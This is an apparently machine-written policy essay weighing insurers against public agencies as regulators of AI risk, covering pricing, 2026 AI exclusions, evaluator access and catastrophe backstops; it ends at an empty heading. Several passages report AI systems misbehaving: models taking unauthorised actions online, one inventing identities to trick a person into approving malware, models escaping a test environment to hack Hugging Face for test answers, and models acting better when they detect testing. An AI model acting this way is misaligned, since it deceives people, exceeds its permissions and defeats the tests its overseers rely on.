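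Trout says insurers already know some of these costs, such as that of an intellectual property lawsuit. The CSIS report expresses more doubt, and lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It attributes these losses to the same kind of failure, in which an AI system confidently produces false content. But the Anthropic case was about pirated books used in training, and another listed loss, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, involved criminals using a deepfake. An underwriter who priced these three kinds of loss separately would face less uncertainty than the range suggests, but still a good deal.

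Insurers do best when they can precisely measure the risk they cover. Under Munich Re's policies for AI performance, the insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such guarantees can work but doubt that the method extends to the broader dangers that people want liability insurers to control.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is more optimistic that insurers can price several kinds of loss, including hallucination, bias and leaks of sensitive information, partly because several insurers already quote prices for them. Those quotes are weak evidence that the prices are right, since insurers also quoted prices for ransomware before claims surged in 2019 and 2020.

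An underwriter can also assess how much damage a system could do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing insurance for AI agents by what data they can read, whether they can delete files or run programs, how far a mistake could spread and how easily someone could undo it. An agent that only ranks applicants would then cost less to insure than one that also sends the rejections and deletes the CVs. All but one of the 10,037 public cyber incidents checked in the paper fit its categories. That suggests the categories are broad enough, but an insurer can't use it to predict how often agents will cause claims, and the paper doesn't try to estimate this.

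Testing is least informative about rare disasters. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because a system with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 3,000 failures. A model might also behave better when it detects a test, and an update can make earlier results obsolete. Public agencies face these limits as much as insurers do.

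### How far outsiders lag behind developers

Underwriters can't test an AI system without access to it, and they often don't know that it exists. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in the market about AI. According to CSIS, the association found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI and collect few details when they sell a policy.

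Underwriters at Beazley now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Panos Leledakis, who trains insurance professionals, says that his peers are considering whether a company has rules for using AI, controls access to data and trains its staff. He could not confirm that this was yet a standard or decisive part of underwriting. These questions are sensible, but they resemble those on the old cyber questionnaires, and a company with a well-written AI policy could still have a badly biased product.

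Frontier models are even harder for insurers to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to organisations it had vetted. The restriction may have been good for safety, but it also kept most underwriters from examining a model that could change the cost of their cyber policies. In an analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". It also blamed public benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

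A developer has the test results, the training records and the engineers who built the model, so it will usually understand the model better than an insurer that gets a summary once a year, though it may not understand it well. Trout and colleagues concede that traditional actuarial modelling will struggle to keep pace with frontier AI. They propose continuing to test during the policy period and making AI agents record what they do, so that an investigator can work out what went wrong.

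### Do public agencies do any better?

Agencies have an advantage in collecting data because they can require companies to report it. California's breach law produced the figures that the first cyber insurers used. But Congress waited until 2022 to require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents in general. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the government lost two decades by assuming that insurers would gather the information.

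The frontier AI laws in California and New York started earlier in the life of the technology, but they require companies to report only the most serious incidents. If the screening company's software turned away a thousand older applicants, the company would not have to report it under either law. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on the system that lets American pilots report mistakes confidentially. It considers this the cheapest of its proposals and the one on which the others depend.

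Agencies have no such advantage in telling dangerous companies from safe ones. Cyber insurers sorted companies by revenue and sector because they couldn't assess security directly. The state laws on frontier AI base their heavier duties on computing power and revenue, which are just as crude. The thresholds could miss a small developer with a dangerous model and cover a cautious large one.

Legislators don't know which safeguards work either. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding what to require. For example, a 2025 IBM study they cite found that 97 per cent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked proper access controls for their AI. That figure alone doesn't show that making access controls compulsory would help, because companies that escaped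 a breach may have lacked them just as often.

Some governments have hired people who can test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, recruited researchers from leading AI companies. According to CSIS, the institute disclosed in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. One model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that contained malware. An insurer waiting for claims would have learned about this behaviour much later. However, the tests don't measure how often models cause harm in ordinary use, and the result also suggests that the testers hadn't fully contained the models.

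Staff who can judge AI risk are expensive. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what a frontier developer can pay. Participants in the RAND panel warned that any system for governing AI would need a large initial investment in money and expertise. Insurers compete for the same researchers, and they can pay more than a government usually does, but only if the premiums from a handful of developers justify it.

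The British institute began without any legal power to demand access to a model, so it has depended on developers' cooperation. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The European Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code where necessary. It can fine a developer that refuses.

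An insurer can ask for the same access as a condition of cover, but only a developer that wants the policy has to agree. Frontier developers can't buy as much cover as they want, and the largest can afford to do without it. The Commission's powers apply to a developer whether or not it is insured.

### Could officials leave the expertise to insurers?

Weil's proposal would avoid much of the recruitment problem, because insurers would employ the specialists and officials would mainly check that insurers could pay their claims. Governments already supervise insurers this way without being experts on every insured factory or ship.

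But checking whether an insurer can pay AI claims requires estimating how likely those claims are. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion policies to four frontier developers and has no other business. It believes each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion claim in the coming year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one claim is then about 0.4 per cent. The European standard of 99.5 per cent confidence would not require the insurer to hold any capital against these policies, because the chance of a claim is below 0.5 per cent.

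If each developer's true chance of a claim is 1 in 500, the chance of at least one claim is about 0.8 per cent, and the insurer needs roughly $1 billion. So a supervisor who couldn't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500 wouldn't know whether the insurer needed $1 billion or nothing. In practice, supervisors add safety margins and make insurers prepare for specific disasters, but somebody has to decide what an AI disaster would look like and how many policies it would affect.

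Officials would still need less expertise than if they had to write detailed safety rules for every developer, because they could set a deliberately high capital requirement and let insurers argue for a lower one. Weil is probably right that the state could manage with a smaller technical staff under this system, but it would still need some.

### Hiring the same evaluators

Neither insurers nor agencies would have to do all the testing. METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, have both tested models for developers before release. An insurer could pay for such an evaluation before selling a policy, as Weil suggests. An agency could hire the same organisations, and the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. CSIS recommends that governments license verification organisations and develop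 standards for them to check against, partly so that insurers could use the results.

Insurers and agencies would then have similar expertise, and the quality of their judgments would depend heavily on what developers let evaluators see. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. Some developers have since given evaluators fuller access, but unless the law requires access, developers still decide who gets it and on what terms.

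Those terms affect what an evaluator can find out. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator who sees only the public version can't easily tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter is blocking it. The difference matters if somebody steals the model and removes the filter. Evaluators also need enough time, the version the developer plans to release, and permission to report bad results to whoever hired them. An insurer could insist on all this in its contract and an agency could get it through legislation, but an evaluator working at the developer's invitation has to negotiate for it.

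Evaluators' mistakes would also be more dangerous if insurers and agencies all relied on the same few evaluators. American Nuclear Insurers and the NRC tend to agree about which reactors are badly run, and their agreement is reassuring because each sends its own inspectors. If an AI insurer and a public agency both relied on one METR evaluation, their agreement would not be further evidence that the evaluation was right. The insurer could charge too little and the agency could approve the release because METR had missed the same danger.

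## Who can act faster, insurers or lawmakers?

AI Central's *The coverage gap*, a newsletter essay, argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. An insurer can exclude AI risks from a policy when it renews, usually once a year, without needing a legislature, inspectors or a judge. American insurers tested this in 2026, while lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels were introducing or postponing their own rules.

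### The exclusions of 2026

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording that most American liability insurers build on, published forms that exclude generative AI from coverage. Insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The exclusions for general liability insurance, the basic business policy covering claims for injury and damage, took effect in January 2026.

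The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the project, even if people did all the other work. Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. WR Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that someone suing a business could therefore remove the business's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

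CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that had filed for AI exclusions. The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. The newest figures come from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors and so has an interest in publicising gaps in their cover. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, so the total is a poor measure of how many insurers are involved. Seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the filings in early 2026.

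That last figure comes from the data firm Insuraviews, whose research Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises for insurance agents. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved a little over 41 per cent of the filings, a much lower rate than The Information found. But regulators had rejected fewer than 1 per cent, and most of the rest were probably still waiting for a decision. If so, regulators had approved more than 97 per cent of the filings they had decided. When they rejected a filing, it was often because its wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI.

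### Filing an exclusion and using it

Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG filed one and said it had no plans to apply it. In some states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it within a set period, so insurers have a reason to file early. Big “I” calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter might add only to the riskiest clients' policies. If insurers used exclusions selectively, a company would have some reason to show that it was careful, because it might then keep its coverage.

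Nobody seems to know how often insurers have attached the forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, ISO's parent company, could not say how many insurers were adopting them when he spoke to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that she expected rapid adoption, but that competition might hold insurers back because few businesses want a policy that excludes something they use every day. Brokers are also pushing back. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers excluded AI broadly. Doyle added that there had been very few claims so far.

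The exclusions probably still applied to only a small part of the market by mid-year. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that in July, Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure was in older policies that don't mention AI. Some people in the industry dismissed the warning as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Still, in September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI.

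Annual renewal also slows down an insurer that has already decided to change its terms. If its policies renew evenly through the year and it starts attaching the ISO exclusion in January 2026, the exclusion will be in about half its policies by the end of June and all of them by the end of December, about 17 months after ISO published the form.

### Refusing cover or setting terms

CSIS describes what most insurers are doing as "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers could require certain safeguards as a condition of covering a company's AI, but many are instead securing the right to refuse cover no matter what safeguards the company has. As part of its remedy, CSIS recommends licensed verifiers, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored CSIS's research.

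Insurers' withdrawal of cover may still make some companies more careful, if only because they can no longer rely on an insurer to pay for the harm they cause. But a blanket exclusion gives a careful company no advantage over a careless one, and it leaves injured people with less chance of compensation if the company can't pay the damages itself.

An exclusion also can't change the behaviour of a company that hasn't noticed it, and AI Central points out that exclusions often appear in the fine print of renewed policies. Contractors, at least, do not seem to have been put off using AI so far, although CSIS fears that exclusions will slow its adoption. In a survey cited by Rosanes, 38 per cent of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17 per cent the year before.

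*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) is more hopeful about insurers' withdrawal from AI cover. It argues that companies that can't get cover will want safety standards that bring insurers back, much as nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication common. This works only if insurers return with terms that companies can meet.

A few insurers have begun to make cover depend on how companies manage their AI. AIUC, which already requires an audit, has outside evaluators repeat their tests every quarter. QBE will pay certain fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only if the policyholder can show that it followed the Act's governance rules. Insuraviews expects other insurers to write two versions of their exclusions, a blanket one for most clients and a milder one for companies that disclose their use of AI and allow an audit. Offering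 milder terms on those conditions would bring insurers much closer to setting a standard.

Other new policies do less to control conduct. CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced on 25 June that it would write AI explicitly into seven of its policies. It presented the change mainly as a way to make clear to customers what they were already buying. Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio* notes that CFC didn't create a separate AI policy because it sees AI as speeding up existing risks. Clearer wording helps a business decide how much cover to buy, but it doesn't by itself give the business a reason to be safer.

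Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell a separate AI policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or fails to stay within established controls. Cowbell's announcement lists no safeguards that a buyer must have. The definition of an AI Incident might still encourage some safeguards, because a business that never set limits for its agent could find it hard to prove that the agent exceeded them.

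### How long the laws took

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed Wiener's milder SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

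New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day Cowbell's policy goes on sale.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days beforehand the EU postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay may also affect QBE's policy, since policyholders will have fewer duties to comply with in the meantime.

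| Measure | First public step | Takes effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's generative AI exclusion | July 2025 | From January 2026, as policies renew | 6 to 17 months |
| CFC's AI wording for media companies | June 2026 | July 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Cowbell's AI policy | November 2026 | January 2027 | 7 weeks |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
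| EU duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Over 6 years |

The table slightly understates how long insurers take, because they announce a policy when it is nearly finished, whereas a legislature debates a bill in public from the start. It also understates the time behind SB 53, which built on nearly a year of work on SB 1047. Even counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months, not much longer than the ISO exclusion needs to reach the last policyholder. SB 53 also applied to every large frontier developer in the state on the same day.

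Legislators can move faster when a measure is narrow. The EU took about eight months to agree the postponement. The same amendment's ban on apps that make fake nude images began to apply on 2 December 2026, four months after the amendment became law. A law can also be weakened after it takes effect. AI Central describes three state AI laws that took effect in January 2026 and were soon involved in disputes over an executive order that seeks to override them.

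### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Insurers can exclude a new risk faster than they can learn to cover it. Cyber insurance took about two decades to develop. CSIS dates the first policies to the late 1990s, when underwriters were guessing at the risk and offered very low limits. Insurers gradually removed hacking and data losses from their standard policies during the 2000s and 2010s, and a separate market grew to cover them. Cyber insurance became mainstream only after large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 had given insurers enough claims to study.

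In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) thinks AI is following the same pattern on a faster timeline. That is clearly true of the exclusions. Pricing may also come sooner, since AI insurers can copy the structure of cyber policies and test systems before selling cover. But they will still need claims data to learn which safeguards prevent losses.

Insurers acted quickly on ransomware once they were losing money. Attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, while many insurers were still competing for customers on price. By the end of 2021, the price of American cyber cover had more than doubled in a year, according to Marsh's price index, and many insurers refused to renew a policy unless the client used multi-factor authentication. Insurers changed their terms across much of the market in little more than one round of renewals, which few legislatures could have matched. But they did so only after a year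 or two of heavy losses, and prices began to fall again in 2023. Waiting for losses would be a poor strategy for a danger that might first appear as a catastrophe.

Liability insurers face a further delay, because a court may take years to decide who owes what. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its hiring tools discriminated against applicants by age, race and disability. CSIS still called the case a live test in September 2026. For more than three years, then, an insurer of similar software could not be sure whether the seller would be liable at all. It could still raise its prices or exclude hiring software within a year, before any verdict, because it pays lawyers from the start and must set money aside for the claim. But it couldn't easily work out how large a discount to give a company that tests for bias.

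Courts also decide what an exclusion means. After the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion because their policies excluded acts of war. An appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Merck was claiming for its own losses, but a dispute over liability cover could last just as long. Lyons expects similar fights over AI exclusions. Until judges settle what "arising out of" generative AI means, the builder who used AI for one estimate won't know whether the policy covers the finished house.

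### Acting within days

A public agency can act under an existing law instead of waiting for a new one. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, 11 days after OpenAI discovered a fault that had exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy information and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. The authority relied on the EU's general data protection law, which had taken more than six years to get from proposal to enforcement in 2018.

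The American regulator of pipeline security acted just as quickly, but it too waited for a disaster. Criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline with ransomware on 7 May 2021, and its owner shut it down for several days. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, and in July it ordered specific protections. Insurers were raising prices and tightening their conditions in the same months. The agency had been responsible for pipeline security for almost 20 years, but before the attack it had relied on voluntary guidelines instead of using its powers.

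Under the new frontier AI laws, officials should at least learn of a serious incident quickly, within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the California office that collects the incident reports has no power under SB 53 to order a model off the market. The federal government has stronger tools, and CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

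Some insurers can also act within days. During the war between the United States and Iran, marine insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026. They could do this because marine war policies usually let the insurer cancel at a few days' notice. Ordinary business policies are harder to change, because American states generally allow an insurer to cancel one during the year only for listed reasons, such as unpaid premiums, fraud or a large increase in the risk.

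A frontier developer may release several models in that year, so Weil's plan would make the insurer reassess the developer after certain changes. Insurers could write such a clause into their policies today, but a reassessment like METR's evaluation of o3 would take about three weeks, and the insurer would then have to negotiate new terms or threaten to end the cover. An agency with emergency powers could order the model suspended first and investigate afterwards.

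Even that may be too slow for some dangers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. If a newly released model helped criminals exploit such flaws, the first attacks could be over before an incident report was due. Only safeguards in place at release could prevent those attacks, so an insurer or agency would have to require the safeguards beforehand.

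## Which AI harms would insurance leave uncovered?

An insurer has a financial reason to require a safeguard only if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Some AI disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay. A fault in a widely used model might cause claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, which is much harder to insure than the same number of unrelated accidents. Liability insurers also wouldn't pay for a harm if no court would hold anyone liable for it.

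### How much cover AI companies can buy

Specialist AI insurers sell fairly small policies. According to CSIS, Armilla, which sells AI cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Either limit would cover the $14 million owed by the hiring software company in the earlier example. Frontier developers face much larger claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to put at risk) for frontier developers.

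In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. This settlement, for one lawsuit in which nobody was physically hurt, was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. CSIS says Anthropic was paying from its own funds, while Sellers (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid some of it. Larger policies might not have helped, because Anthropic downloaded the books on purpose and liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm. The settlement is therefore better evidence of how large AI claims can be than of a shortage of cover.

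In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that insurance could fall short in a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from its own shareholders, so they tend to list anything that could go wrong. Still, the warning about insurance agrees with what Kalinich and Trout have heard from insurers.

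A developer without enough insurance may still be able to pay victims. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, so it could presumably raise the money for another $1.5 billion settlement. For claims of that size against the richest developers, the main effect of limited cover is that no insurer has enough at stake to inspect those developers closely. Captive insurers, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered, wouldn't change this because they pay claims with their owners' money.

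The shortage matters more for compensation when the company being sued is small. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers have similar terms. If the hiring company pays $200,000 a year for its model and the model's bias costs it $14 million, it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. Several developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims for discrimination, injury or death.

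The wording of a business's policies may also leave a loss uncovered. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most cyber policies require a human intruder, or malicious code that a human deployed, so Hugging Face's policy might not cover the break-in. Insurers can fix this fairly easily by rewriting the definition of an intrusion.

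CSIS makes such gaps look larger than they are. It cites a table comparing 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance, and counts about 80 per cent of the combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy that covers each risk, and nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement.

### The Berliner criteria

Insurers have a standard list of nine criteria for deciding whether they can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies the criteria to generative AI. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives.

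| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | One fault could disrupt whole industries |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and large-scale misinformation could make typical claims expensive |
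| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate and pool | There is little data yet, though there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check a customer's AI systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small businesses |
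| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy as much cover as they need | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover is consistent with society's values | Policymakers may object to insuring harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is reasonably clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

A summary of Jia and colleagues' assessment lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS gives the same list in one place but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency, which the original assessment treats as a problem that time will probably solve.

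Jia and colleagues call their ratings inherently subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. A risk that fails a criterion can still be insurable. Insurers have covered satellites and reactors despite having almost no record of past losses. The assessment also considers only risks to businesses and omits harms to society such as election deepfakes, so it probably understates how much AI harm insurance would leave uncovered.

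The assessment included a survey of 600 people involved in buying insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it, a share that Jia and colleagues thought surprisingly high. Businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were among the keenest to get cover. They may have learned from experience, but their interest could also be a sign of adverse selection.

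### One fault, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim. It can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, they will cost more than $130 million in only about one year in 600.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses rent the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year that a fault in the model causes a claim at all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year out of a hundred, so it needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for risking that money, each business's premium would rise from about $10,000 to about $60,000, although no business is more likely to claim.

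*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* expresses the average cost of covering N customers as Nm + qNL, where m is the average cost of a customer's ordinary claims, q is the chance of a failure that affects every customer, and L is the average loss per customer if that failure happens. The second term can be small because q is small, even if the failure would bankrupt the insurer. The paper therefore suggests leaving ordinary claims to private insurers and covering shared failures through a public or pooled scheme.

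Reinsurance usually helps with large losses by spreading them around the world. A reinsurer that covers hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan is unlikely to pay for both in the same week. But businesses in Florida and Japan may rent the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses in both places at once. Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

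Some shared failures are less damaging, however. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cyber-risk modeling firm CyberCube estimated the cost to cyber insurers at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which they could afford. Businesses also use the same AI model for different purposes, so a fault that ruins medical summaries might not affect hiring software. An insurer can reduce the danger further by limiting how many of its customers depend on one developer.

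If insurers exclude these losses instead, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, the developer may not face much of the cost either. Suppose each of the 10,000 businesses pays $50,000 a year for the model and loses $1 million because of the fault. Under contracts like OpenAI's, the developer would owe them at most $500 million of their $10 billion in losses. People outside those contracts could still sue the developer, but they would have to prove it was at fault. Only the developer could have repaired the model, so this arrangement puts much of the cost on businesses that could do little to prevent the losses.

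### Harms that nobody has to pay for

Larger insurance policies would not help with harms for which nobody owes damages. If an AI system spreads lies that change the result of an election, voters usually can't sue, as Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Other harms are spread so thinly that suing isn't worthwhile for any one victim. If a pricing system overcharges 20 million people by $3 each, they lose $60 million in total, but the company will probably never repay it unless a lawyer organises a class action.

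Some victims, such as applicants who never learn why hiring software rejected them, can't show who caused the harm. Weil also describes how one developer could make the whole industry more dangerous. If it publishes information that helps its rivals catch up, the leading companies may respond by rushing out unsafe products. People injured by those products could sue the companies that made them, but not the developer that published the information.

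A company can also do harm without breaking any legal duty. Someone might bypass a model's safeguards and use it to run an enormous scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability under current negligence law if it had done all the usual testing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would make the developer liable, but it would not help workers who lose their jobs to lawful automation. Few people think an employer should owe damages simply for buying better software.

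The worst AI harms would be too large for insurance to cover. American agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million. On that measure, a disaster that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion, which is more than any developer and its insurer could pay together. A still larger disaster might leave no functioning courts, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

### A backstop modelled on terrorism insurance

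Governments have stepped in before when insurers could not bear the largest losses. Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Under TRIA, each insurer first pays its losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The federal government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses across all insurers reach $100 billion in a year.

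A similar scheme for AI would do a lot to compensate victims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that it could cover larger losses than private pools or catastrophe bonds. However, a $100 billion cap would be less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Weil cites as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Weil notes that Congress could set a higher cap.

The scheme would probably make insurers less interested in safety. Suppose a safeguard would prevent another $100 million in losses after an insurer has already paid its share. The government would have paid $80 million of that, so the insurer saves only $20 million. TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance for this help, although the government can recover some of its costs through later surcharges. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues regard TRIA as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The problem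 could be worse for AI, because developers can do far more to make their models safer than the owner of an office block can do to stop terrorists.

CSIS therefore prefers that the industry pay before the government does, as in nuclear insurance. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, developers would jointly pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. CSIS warns that the nuclear system fits AI imperfectly, because the United States has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places, while AI has millions of uses. But there are only a few frontier developers. If the law made them liable for their models' failures, the government would not need to track every business that used those models.

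A government backstop would also be hard to pass. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a TRIA-style backstop as the option least likely to win support soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Congress passed the nuclear scheme before any serious accident at a commercial reactor because it wanted utilities to build reactors they would not have built otherwise. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers, who are already building without a backstop.

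### The state as insurer of last resort

A government that promises in advance to pay for disasters can demand something in return. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. They also suggest that insurers could base their prices partly on government tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, since private evaluators could not produce the same results.

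Trout made a more ambitious proposal in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to pay the government a fee based on their chance of causing an uninsurable catastrophe. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would also ask respondents to predict each other's answers, and reward answers that were more common than predicted. It would spend the fees on safety research by matching developers' contributions to the projects they wanted.

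This would give developers a much stronger incentive than a private policy. If experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, the developer's fee would be $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer $500 million a year, compared with about $5 million under the $10 billion insurance requirement in the earlier example. The fee would work even for extinction, because the developer pays beforehand, so nobody has to sue it afterwards.

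But the fee can only be as accurate as the experts' estimates, which might differ by a factor of a hundred. Honest experts can all be wrong, and there is no record of past disasters to correct them. Compensation would also be limited. The government can borrow far more than an insurer, but after a nationwide disaster, many of the victims would be among the taxpayers repaying the debt.

### Making rivals share the bill

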